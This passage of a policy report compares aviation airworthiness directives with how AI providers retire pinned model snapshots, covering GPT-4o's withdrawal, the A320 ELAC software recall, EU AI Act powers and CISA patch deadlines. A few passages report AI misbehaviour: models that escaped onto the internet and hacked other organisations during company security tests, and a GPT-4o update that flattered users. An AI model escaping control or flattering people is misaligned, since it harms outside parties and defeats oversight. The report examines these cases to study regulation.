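| Microsoft, fine-tuned versions | August 2024 | 1 October 2027 | 595 | None named |

The replacement models differ, as do the dates. A company that ran the August 2024 snapshot through both Microsoft and OpenAI would have had to test GPT-5.1 for Microsoft and GPT-6 Luna for OpenAI, and neither model replaced GPT-4o in its staff's ChatGPT accounts. If newer models do handle vulnerable users better, these customers will not all get the same improvement.

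News coverage focused on the date GPT-4o left ChatGPT, when the public lost access. But only 0.1% of ChatGPT users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day in January, whereas 22% of the organisations in Datadog's records were using it in March, after it had left ChatGPT. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts people and the second counts organisations. Still, from April onwards almost everyone who talked to GPT-4o did so through a product that a business had built on it, and many of them probably didn't know they were using it. On 14 October, OpenAI also removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and kept it in the API.

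The case shows that removing a model from the provider's own app has no effect on the businesses that pinned it, and the same would be true if the reason for removing it were serious. The 335 days don't measure exposure to a known flaw, unlike the days counted for the hypothetical flaw in Claude Sonnet 3.7. The one flaw that OpenAI identified and repaired was in a ChatGPT version, and it was gone nine months before the withdrawal. OpenAI also gave ordinary product reasons for the withdrawal.

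None of the evidence about GPT-4o described here links a harm to a pinned API snapshot. The reports of people it drew into delusion or dependency, and the lawsuits against OpenAI, are about ChatGPT. The lack of such evidence is only a weak sign that the snapshots were harmless, because someone who gets a damaging reply in a shop's chat window usually can't see which company's model wrote it, let alone which snapshot. A complaint would normally go to the shop and might never mention GPT-4o.

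## How does an airworthiness directive make every operator take a fix?

An airworthiness directive makes it illegal for any operator to fly an affected aircraft without the fix after a deadline. The manufacturer designs the fix, and an aviation authority orders it and sets the deadline. The system doesn't depend on complaints from passengers, who know as little about an aircraft's software as a shop's customers know about the AI model it uses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the American system, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) runs a similar one.

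### From a defect to a binding rule

The type-certificate holder, the company responsible for the approved design, has the first duty. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, it must notify the FAA when it learns of a failure, malfunction or defect in something it made (Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 21.3). It must also develop a design change that corrects the unsafe condition and build that change into the aircraft it makes from then on (section 21.99).

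An FAA panel called the Corrective Action Review Board decides whether the condition is unsafe and needs a directive. The regulations in eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* set two tests. An unsafe condition must exist in the product, and it must be likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. A bolt that one mechanic left loose would fail the second test, but a bolt too weak in the approved design would pass both. For aircraft designed abroad, the FAA usually acts on a finding by the foreign authority that oversees the design.

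How the FAA then issues the directive depends on how urgent the danger is.

| Route | When the FAA uses it | Public comments | When it binds operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, then final rule | The work can wait while people comment | Before the rule is final | From the effective date |
| Immediately adopted rule | The work cannot wait that long | After the FAA adopts the rule | From the effective date |
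| Emergency directive | Danger is so urgent that the FAA can't wait for publication | After the FAA publishes it as a rule | On receipt, and from the published effective date for anyone who did not receive it |

The FAA first issues most directives as proposed rules, which it may change or withdraw after reading the comments. In May 2026 it skipped that step for a rudder problem on the Airbus A320 family. Repainting and repairs can make a rudder heavier, and if a rudder actuator also disconnected, the aircraft could begin to flutter, a vibration that can reduce the crew's control. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 1,996 aircraft on the US register and requires operators to investigate any airframe vibration. It took effect on 15 June, four weeks before comments closed. The FAA said it skipped the proposal because of the risk to the public and because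 operators had to comply in less time than a comment period would have taken.

### Which aircraft, what work and by when

Each directive lists the products it covers, the work they need and a compliance time, after which nobody may fly the aircraft unless that work has been done. A sample directive in the FAA's advisory circular *Airworthiness Directives* (2012) covers one Hawker Beechcraft model, serial numbers UE-1 to UE-439. If a directive lists no serial numbers, it covers every aircraft of that model. Owners who have modified the affected part must still comply, but they can ask the FAA to approve a different way of doing so.

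For the most serious faults, the FAA sets the compliance time as "prior to further flight". For others, it may be within the next 50 hours in service, within the next 10 landings, or within 12 months of the effective date if the danger depends on calendar time. Some directives require repeated inspections. According to the circular, the work cannot always wait until the next annual inspection, despite a common belief that it can.

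Many directives require operators to follow the manufacturer's instructions, which then become part of the directive. If the two conflict, the operator must follow the directive.

### The operator's duty

Under section 39.7, anyone who operates an aircraft that does not meet an applicable directive breaks the law. Section 39.9 makes each flight a separate violation. Section 91.403 makes the owner or operator "primarily responsible" for keeping the aircraft airworthy, which includes complying with directives. The FAA interprets "operate" to include causing or authorising a flight, as well as piloting the aircraft.

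The owner or operator must also keep a record of each directive that applies, with its number, its revision date and how the aircraft complies. If the work recurs, the record must include when it is next due. The mechanic who does the work must record it too. An FAA inspector can therefore find a missed directive by reading the maintenance log, without taking the aircraft apart.

The FAA's lawyers wrote in *Airworthiness Directives Legal Interpretation* that operators have an "ongoing obligation" to keep a required modification in place after the work is finished. An airline can't install a corrected part and later put the old one back.

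An emergency directive binds only people who actually receive it, and the FAA sends it to the aircraft's registered owner. A company that leases an aircraft may not hear about the danger if the owner doesn't pass the message on. The FAA acknowledges this gap in its circular and closes it by publishing the directive as a rule, but that can take weeks.

### Why a manufacturer's bulletin is not enough

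Manufacturers also write to operators directly, often in a service bulletin, which recommends an inspection, a repair or a change. By itself, a bulletin is generally advisory for private operators. The FAA's *MacMillan 2011 Legal Interpretation* (2011) explains that requiring operators to follow every bulletin would in effect let private companies make rules without the public notice and comment that the law requires.

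A manufacturer's bulletin becomes binding when a directive mandates it. The FAA's *Siilats 2015 Legal Interpretation* (2015) also describes a narrower case. An operator that adopts a manufacturer's recommended inspection programme must carry out any inspections from bulletins that were in the programme on the day it was adopted. The manufacturer can't add to the operator's legal duties by issuing another bulletin later.

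An airline is probably bound by the bulletins that its required maintenance programme includes, rather than by everything a manufacturer sends. The FAA said, in an answer on maintenance rules quoted by the law firm Shackelford, that a bulletin is mandatory only if it is incorporated into another document that makes its requirements mandatory. AVweb's *AOPA*, a news item about a pilots' association that campaigned on the issue, summarises bulletins more loosely as "generally required" for aircraft in commercial operations.

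An accident investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows how an advisory notice can fail. In May 2020 Boeing sent MD-80 series operators a bulletin recommending a preflight procedure that would reveal jammed elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. A jet with jammed elevators later ran off a runway. According to the NTSB's *Jammed Flight Control and Failure to Implement Preflight Procedure Led to Jet's Runway Excursion*, the operator, Everts Air Cargo, had not downloaded the bulletin and did not know what was in it. The first officer who inspected the aircraft had never heard of the new procedure. The NTSB found that the failure to perform it was one cause of the crash.

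### Enforcement, from a flight school to Southwest

Ace Pilot Training, a flight school with about eight aircraft, tried to blame its repair shop for missed directive deadlines. During a routine check, an FAA inspector found that Ace had flown three aircraft past those deadlines. On a Mooney, the school had missed a lubrication of the flight controls and landing gear, due at least every 100 hours, and a test of the ignition switch. On two Pipers, it had missed the replacement of oil cooler hoses, which can burst and stop the engine. The three aircraft had flown 34 to 48 hours past the deadlines.

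Ace argued that the repair shop had inspected the aircraft and returned them to service. The first judge largely agreed. He found one violation, because the shop's maintenance director testified that he had told Ace's owner that the Mooney's lubrication was due in 2.2 flying hours. For the other three alleged violations, the judge thought Ace could reasonably rely on the shop.

The FAA appealed to its own Administrator, who decides such appeals, and won. In *In the Matter of Ace Pilot Training* (2005), the Administrator held that Ace had its own duty, separate from the shop's, to know when the work was due and make sure it was done. The shop had inspected the aircraft before the directives' deadlines, so it returned airworthy aircraft, which Ace then flew past those deadlines. The school would have seen the problem if it had looked briefly at its own compliance sheets. The Administrator also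 found it fair to expect owners to know which directives applied, since the FAA publishes them free online.

The Administrator also found that flying without complying was careless or reckless, but added no separate penalty for that. The FAA had asked for $30,000. The decision's opening gives the first judge's penalty as $500, but a later passage gives $5,000. The Administrator set the penalty at $8,000 because of Ace's size. Shackelford points out that in lawsuits after an accident, some state courts let an owner argue that it had delegated maintenance, but that this defence will not work against the FAA.

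The FAA also fines individuals, and it upheld a $3,700 penalty against an operator named Whitley, who had flown an aircraft that didn't comply with three directives and was overdue for its annual inspection.

In the best-known airline case, Southwest Airlines flew 46 aircraft on 59,791 flights between June 2006 and March 2007 without mandatory inspections for fatigue cracks in the fuselage. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty in March 2008. Southwest settled for $7.5 million, according to AviationPros' *FAA Settles Southwest Airlines Civil Penalty for $7.5 Million*, and that amount would double if the airline did not make specific safety improvements. FlightGlobal reported 13 of these improvements, with staged deadlines, and the FAA said they went well beyond its minimum requirements.

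The settlement came to about $125 a flight, which is little for a passenger jet. The extra requirements and the publicity may have cost Southwest more. The case shows that airlines can miss a directive for months before anyone acts. FindLaw cites a Reuters report that FAA whistleblowers had taken their concerns about Southwest to Congress. The airline maintained that it had always operated safely.

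The Seattle Times reports that in May 2013 American Airlines and three subsidiaries agreed to pay $24.9 million, then the FAA's largest penalty against an airline. The case arose from the 2008 grounding of American's MD-80 fleet over its wiring. The newspaper also describes a smaller case, in which the FAA alleged that Southwest had flown two Boeing 737s on more than 20 flights each without properly installing a ground wire that a directive on lightning strikes required.

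### The A320 software update

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancun to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigators, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa.

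The suspected cause was one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which send commands to the elevators. In a defect report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue wrote that it had replaced the second computer, tested the system and found it fit for service. This fixed only one aircraft, and others with the same software kept flying.

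Airbus traced the problem to a software version called L104. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the alert it sent to operators on 28 November, reports that solar flares could affect one type of ELAC running that version. Intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls need. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command, far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Hepher's *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows* (2025) reports that Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters it was not responsible for the software. EASA's directive names Airbus as the holder of the design approval, but its orders apply to the aircraft's operators.

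EASA issued its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) on the same day as the alert, without its usual consultation. The directive took effect at 23:59 UTC on Saturday 29 November, about 32 hours after Airbus signed the alert. From then on, operators had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, though they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. They could not put L104 back on a corrected aircraft, or convert an unaffected aircraft into an affected one.

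The FAA sent its own emergency directive to US owners and operators on 28 November, and it bound each of them on receipt. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), published on 5 January, extended the directive to anyone who had not received it. The FAA acted before investigators had established the cause. In its report two months later, the NTSB still called the software design a "possible" contributing factor, and the investigation was continuing.

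The US directive covered 2,007 aircraft, of which only about 550 were likely to need work. Whether an aircraft was at risk depended on its design as well as its software. Airbus listed newer-engined models with L104, but listed older-engined ones only if they also had particular wingtips or a function that reduces loads on the wing. The FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, at $255 each, or $140,250 for all US operators. The estimate excludes parts, for which the FAA had no figure, and the cost of cancelled flights.

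Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) reports, citing industry sources, that about two-thirds of the affected jets had to go back to the previous software, L103+. A mechanic carried a device called a data loader into the cockpit, connected it by cable and loaded the old version onto both computers. Where the computer or aircraft could not accept software this way, mechanics had to replace both computers with units that already ran L103+.

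### How fast the fleet complied

Airbus estimated that about 6,000 aircraft worldwide might be affected, roughly half of the A320 family in service. On Monday 1 December, three days after its alert, Airbus (2025) announced that fewer than 100 still needed the work. The speed varied between airlines. The table draws on ch-aviation, an aviation news and data service, and on *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

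| Airline | Aircraft affected | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| American Airlines | 209, after a first estimate of about 340 | Expected to do nearly all on 29 November and the rest on 30 November |
| IndiGo | About 200 | Nearly all done by the morning of 29 November, with no cancellations |
| JetBlue | 150 | Expected to have 137 back in service by 1 December, with about 20 flights cancelled that day |
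| Turkish Airlines | 8 | Checked on 29 November |
| Wizz Air | Not stated | All done by the morning of 29 November |
| Avianca | Not stated | Stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December |

Missing information caused some of the early confusion. The alert did not list the affected aircraft by serial number, so airlines had to work out which of their aircraft it covered, and several then lowered their estimates of how many were affected. According to Dawn's industry sources, Airbus did not have complete, up-to-date information on which software version each aircraft was running, because operators report changes with a delay. At least one major airline also had too few data loaders to update dozens of jets at once.

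The hardest cases were generally older jets that needed new computers. Initial estimates were that 1,000 jets needed them, but industry sources later lowered that number. On Monday, Airbus counted fewer than 100 aircraft still to be fixed, which suggests that most of these older jets were finished quickly or turned out not to need the work.

Airlines complied quickly partly because they had flown with the fix, L103+, before and mechanics could load it in a few hours. A directive that required a newly designed part would have had to allow more time or ground the aircraft until Airbus could make enough parts. The full response time also includes the 29 days between the JetBlue flight and the alert, when aircraft with L104 carried passengers because no authority could order a correction until someone had found the fault.

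### When the older version is the safe one

EASA describes the fault as a susceptibility that a software update, L104, had introduced. Airbus found that all earlier versions for the same type of computer were unaffected, so only airlines that had kept their software up to date by installing L104 needed the fix, which was to undo the update.

Airbus's alert lists L104 as supporting a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard", which suggests that the update was meant to improve safety, so going back to the earlier software may have lost some of that improvement. Airbus also had to revise pilots' documents to match the earlier software.

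The directive banned a particular version and named a replacement, so it could require operators to return to an earlier version. A general rule that operators must run the latest software would have kept them on the faulty version until Airbus released a newer one.

EASA revised the order once the urgency had passed. It consulted on a draft from 16 to 30 April 2026 and issued *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) on 8 July, effective 22 July. The new directive keeps the original requirement and identifies the banned computers by part number. It gives operators of affected aircraft seven days to amend their flight manuals, and lets them comply by following service bulletins that Airbus had issued in December. Operators can now install L103+ or any later computer that Airbus approves for the aircraft, as long as it isn't banned.

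## Does AI have anything that works like a directive?

No authority in the European Union or the United States has a system for ordering every business that uses a flawed AI snapshot to stop using it by a set date. Unlike aircraft makers, hosts can switch a snapshot off for all their customers at once, because they run the model themselves. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has also been able to demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. In software security, a US agency already sets deadlines for government offices to fix known flaws, which is closer to a directive than anything written for AI.

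### A retirement notice next to a directive

For most business customers, a retirement notice is the only message that ever forces them off a snapshot.

| | Airworthiness directive | Retirement notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a condition is unsafe | An aviation authority, often after a report from the type-certificate holder | Nobody has to; the company decides to stop serving the snapshot |
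| Who issues the order | The authority | The provider or reseller, each for its own service |
| Whom it binds | Every operator of an affected aircraft | Nobody in law, but the snapshot stops working for that company's customers |
| What sets the deadline | The danger, and how long the work takes | The company's notice policy, mostly two weeks to six months |
| Is the flaw disclosed? | Yes, with the work that corrects it | Rarely; the notice gives dates and usually a replacement |
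| Who keeps records | The owner or operator, for each aircraft | Nobody has to, but the host can see which snapshot each customer calls |
| What happens to those who ignore it | Each flight is a violation, and the authority can fine the operator | The product fails or moves to another model |

A retirement notice is part of a commercial schedule based mostly on the model's age, while a directive is issued because of a fault. In the A320 case, retiring the oldest software first would have removed the safe version and left the fleet on the faulty one.

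Leaving out the reason also affects how businesses respond. A shop that gets three months' notice and no explanation will sensibly spend that time testing. If it knew that users could manipulate the snapshot into revealing other customers' addresses, it might turn off its chat window that afternoon.

Yet a host can enforce its decision better than any aviation authority. Airbus could not stop anyone from flying with the faulty software, and needed the authorities to ban it. When a host stops serving a snapshot, every business that used it there loses access at once, including those that never read the email. The host also knows which businesses use the snapshot, because each request contains the model's name, whereas airlines had to work out for themselves which jets were affected. Southwest flew jets for months without doing mandatory inspections, but a business can't keep using a snapshot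 that its only host has turned off. Anthropic used this power when it suspended Claude Fable 5 for all users in June 2026.

The weakness is that the host decides whether to withdraw a snapshot. The host earns money from the snapshot and answers to the customers who would lose it, whereas an aviation authority loses no customers when it grounds a fleet. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT in August 2025 because users protested.

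### Where the off switch fails

A company can switch off a model only on machines it controls. If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in an old Claude snapshot, it could withdraw the snapshot from its own API that day, but it would have to ask Amazon to withdraw it from the main Bedrock service, which Amazon runs. Amazon would probably act quickly in an emergency. But it has no published safety exception for Claude, and in an ordinary retirement it can keep a model running for months after Anthropic stops. An airworthiness directive avoids this problem because it applies to an aircraft no matter who sold it or leased it out.

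Some customers pay to keep a retired snapshot on capacity reserved for them. The host can shut off these snapshots too, but it has signed a contract to keep them running. The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut off copies that people have already downloaded. Verint moved its question-answering system to an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B. If Qwen3-32B's developer found a flaw, it could release a corrected version and publish a warning, as a manufacturer does with a service bulletin, but it could not make Verint or its host act on either.

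Even where the switch works, using it can hurt people. Grounding an aircraft keeps its passengers safe and delays them by a day. But if a clinic uses a snapshot to sort patients' messages by urgency and the snapshot disappears overnight, urgent messages wait with all the others, perhaps without anyone noticing, since some software hides the error. Redirecting requests to a newer model avoids the outage but puts the clinic on a model it has never tested. The host has to weigh a known flaw against damage to products it mostly can't see.

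EASA dealt with a similar problem by allowing aircraft to make a few flights, without passengers, to a place of repair. A host could also keep a dangerous snapshot running for a few days, behind a stricter filter, for customers who ask, and cut off everyone else. Neither OpenAI's safety exception nor Microsoft's emergency clause describes such an arrangement.

### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, such as the GPT and Claude models. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, and its powers over the companies that develop the models started on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

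Article 93 is the part of the Act that most resembles a directive. As the European Commission's *Article 93* sets it out, the Commission may request that a provider take one of the following measures:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation;
- put mitigations in place, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" across the EU;
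- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, rewrote large parts of the Act but did not amend Articles 91 to 93 (Council of the EU, 2026, final text).

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap of 1% for refusing to supply information or access, but Article 101 sets the 3% cap for all the breaches it lists.

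Suppose researchers find that an old snapshot readily helps people attack hospital computers. The European Commission would normally start by using *Article 91* of the EU AI Act to request the provider's documents and test results by a deadline. If these were not enough, it could evaluate the snapshot itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lets it demand access to the weights and require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. The Commission could then ask for mitigations or a withdrawal. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, but it can reopen the case if the provider breaks them. Before fining a provider, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to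 the preliminary findings.

Under the same regulation, the Commission can act urgently where there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety. It may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. These measures resemble an emergency directive, but the Commission must first find, at least on the face of the evidence, that the provider has infringed the Act. An aviation authority needs only to find an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, so EASA did not have to show that Airbus had broken a rule before it banned L104. If a provider had complied with the Act and its snapshot still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to use the slower route.

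Most flaws would never reach that point, because "systemic risk" means large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The furniture shop's problem with refunds is far too small to qualify. A model that flatters millions of people into bad decisions might count as harmful manipulation. A regulator could have tried that argument about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but OpenAI rolled it back within days and the Commission had no such powers at the time.

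The Act also gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to meet their duties. These models include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI will retire from its API in January 2027. Probably only a few of the GPT-4o copies that businesses use now will still be running when those duties start, including the fine-tuned versions that Microsoft will host until October 2027.

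Article 93 puts duties only on the provider, not on business customers, and it doesn't mention resellers. If the Commission had a snapshot withdrawn, the provider would have to get its resellers to stop serving it too. Customers would find out when their requests failed or when the provider wrote to them.

### What the Commission has done so far

Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which dates the requests to 29 August, divides them into two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. The monitoring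 question could bring old snapshots to the regulator's attention. The other set asked more than 30 companies about copyright and the training data summaries they had failed to publish. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the companies.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. During the companies' own security tests in the summer, their models had escaped onto the internet and hacked other organisations. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes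 loom*, described the probes as still to come. A case about escapes during testing would give little guidance on old snapshots in customers' products.

None of these accounts mentions a request under Article 93, an interim measure or a fine. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Staffing also limits enforcement. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than large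 fines in the first year. He thinks that having to stop using a system until it can be shown to comply could hurt a company more than a fine.

Under Article 89, a company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model may start the process itself by complaining to the Commission that the model's provider has broken its duties. The Commission must hear the company's views before it closes any resulting proceedings. The shop would have to allege a breach of the Act, for example that the provider withheld information it owed to companies building on its model. A complaint that the snapshot gives bad answers would not be enough. Help Net Security also describes an anonymous channel for the providers' staff and contractors, who could matter here as insiders did in the Southwest case.

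### Incident reports that customers don't see

Providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office under Article 55. The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code and Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

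The Code's reporting duty is similar to a type-certificate holder's duty to report defects to the FAA. In aviation, the report can lead to a public order to every operator. Under the Code, the report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. If a chatbot built on a pinned snapshot contributed to someone's death, the AI Office might know within ten days, while other businesses using the same snapshot could hear nothing until the provider chose to tell them.

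The Act does require providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them, so that those companies can understand what the models can and can't do. That documentation should arguably include known flaws. But the provider only has to make it available, so a business that hasn't looked at it since pinning its snapshot wouldn't learn about a flaw added later.

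### What the Act will ask of the business customer

The duties closest to an aircraft operator's apply only to high-risk systems. These are AI systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring, or built into products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Under the Act, a bank that builds its own loan-screening tool on a pinned snapshot is both the tool's provider and its deployer, meaning the company that uses it.

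The European Commission's *Article 20* covers the bank as the tool's builder. If the bank has reason to consider that the tool doesn't comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell any other companies that use it. The Commission's *Article 26* covers the bank as a user. If the bank has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which might let an inspector reconstruct what the tool did, much as an FAA inspector reads a maintenance log.

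The bank breaks Article 20 only if it had reason to see the problem, whereas an airline breaks the law by flying past a directive's deadline even if nobody there had read the directive. The company most likely to see the problem first is the model's provider. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical help the suppliers will give. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching that duty. A well-advised bank could use the agreement to demand fix notices, though a small company would struggle to get such terms from OpenAI or Google.

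None of this has started yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for the duties of companies that use the systems.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could give a bank a reason to keep its old snapshot, because if replacing the model counts as a significant change, moving to a safer one would subject the bank to the full set of high-risk duties. The Omnibus text does not specify whether a new snapshot counts as one. For tools built on hosted models, the exemption would probably not last long, because the host will retire the snapshot within a few years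 and force the bank to choose a new one.

Under Article 79, if a national authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. The order applies only to that company's system. If a hundred other companies had built similar tools on the same snapshot, the authority would have to find and examine each of them.

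The Omnibus gave the AI Office a stronger version of this power over systems whose maker also developed the model, such as ChatGPT. The Office can order the company to fix the system by a set deadline and charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It must publish its decisions. These powers would cover ChatGPT, where OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o, but not the shops and plugins that were still using the model through the API.

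| Rule in the AI Act | Starts | Who must act | Does it make a business customer leave a flawed snapshot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93, measures requested by the Commission | 2 August 2026 | The model's provider | No, but the customer may lose the snapshot |
| AI Office orders about a provider's own apps | 2026 | The provider | No |
| Article 55, incident reports | 2 August 2025; enforced from 2 August 2026 | Providers of the most advanced models | No |
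| Article 79, orders by national authorities | 2026, but little to enforce before the high-risk rules start | The company responsible for one system | Yes, for that system |
| Article 20, correct or withdraw | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The company that built the high-risk system | Yes, if it has reason to see that the system breaks the Act |
| Article 26, suspend use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The company that uses the high-risk system | Yes, if it has reason to see a risk |

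A chatbot that answers questions about sofas is not a high-risk system, so the furniture shop would have no duty under Articles 20 or 26 even after 2028.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on old versions

Old versions have been a problem in other software for decades, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has rules for them. The law covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Makers must normally handle security flaws for at least five years and keep each security update available for at least ten years after its release.

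A maker that has released a substantially changed version may fix only the latest one and stop fixing older ones. According to Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024), which reproduces the text, this is allowed only if users of the older versions can get the latest one for free and don't have to pay to adapt their existing hardware and software environment.

AI providers would struggle to meet this condition. The rule allows their practice of fixing flaws in the weights only in new snapshots, but customers have to do work to move and sometimes face a higher price. On a plain reading, rewriting prompts would count as adjusting the software environment, since prompts are part of the software around the model, though lawyers could dispute this. A provider under this rule would then have to cover the cost of migration, make snapshots much easier to swap, or find a way to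 repair the old weights.

But the law mostly doesn't cover hosted models. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), a remote service counts only if the product's maker designed it, or had it designed, and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. A phone app that depends on its seller's own model would probably qualify, but a general API that thousands of unrelated businesses call probably would not. The recitals exclude cloud services developed outside the maker's responsibility and point to a separate cybersecurity directive for cloud companies. They also exclude websites that don't support a product's functions, so the shop's chat window isn't covered either.

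The law also concerns cybersecurity, which excludes many model flaws. It would cover weak resistance to prompt injection but not a habit of agreeing with distressed users. Where the law applies, a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to tell affected users about the flaw since September 2026 and, where necessary, what they can do. This is a fix notice in the sense used here, which AI customers lack, and users are free to ignore it.

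### Patching deadlines for US agencies

The closest match to an airworthiness directive comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In November 2021 it issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which created a public list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Each entry names a product, describes the flaw and gives a date by which federal civilian agencies must fix it. The default deadline was two weeks for newly identified flaws and six months for those from before 2021, and CISA could set a shorter one for a grave risk. An agency that can't fix a listed product has to take it off its network.

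This order binds the organisation that uses the software, regardless of who made it, just as an airworthiness directive binds the aircraft's operator. Like the A320 directive, it sets each deadline according to the flaw. Enforcement is much weaker than for an airworthiness directive. CISA tracks agencies' progress and reports on it within the government, but it doesn't fine them, and it can only urge private companies to follow the list.

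The evidence on compliance is encouraging but limited. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws, and had fixed them nine days faster on average than other flaws. These are CISA's own figures, and an average time doesn't show how often agencies met the deadline. Part of the difference may also arise because attackers are already using the listed flaws, so agencies would hurry to fix them anyway.

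CISA's conditions for listing a flaw show what an equivalent for AI would need. The flaw must have an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it, and a clear action that corrects it. For a snapshot, the last condition is usually the easiest to meet, because the action is to move to a named newer version or add a filter. Identifiers are harder because the public catalogue is designed for defects in particular software, and a model's tendency to give in to insistent customers can't be traced to a faulty line of code. The evidence would have to come from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see attacks in their traffic but have no duty to publish them.

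CISA's second condition also helps with an objection to all fix notices, that describing a weakness shows attackers where to aim. Publishing a list that contains only flaws attackers already use gives away little. But the condition also means CISA can list a flaw only after attackers have used it against someone, whereas the FAA can act on a defect before it hurts anyone.

A notice of this kind about the shop's snapshot could give the snapshot's name, along with every alias and reseller name that leads to it, and describe the flaw in a sentence or two. It would also list the affected uses, such as any product that can issue refunds without a person's approval, and state the corrective action and the date. Most of the retirement notices described earlier already contain the name, date and replacement, so the provider would need to add only what is missing. Making the shop comply would be harder,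 because CISA's authority over federal agencies comes from a law about the government's own computers, and no comparable law covers a furniture shop.

### American law and the 2026 proposals

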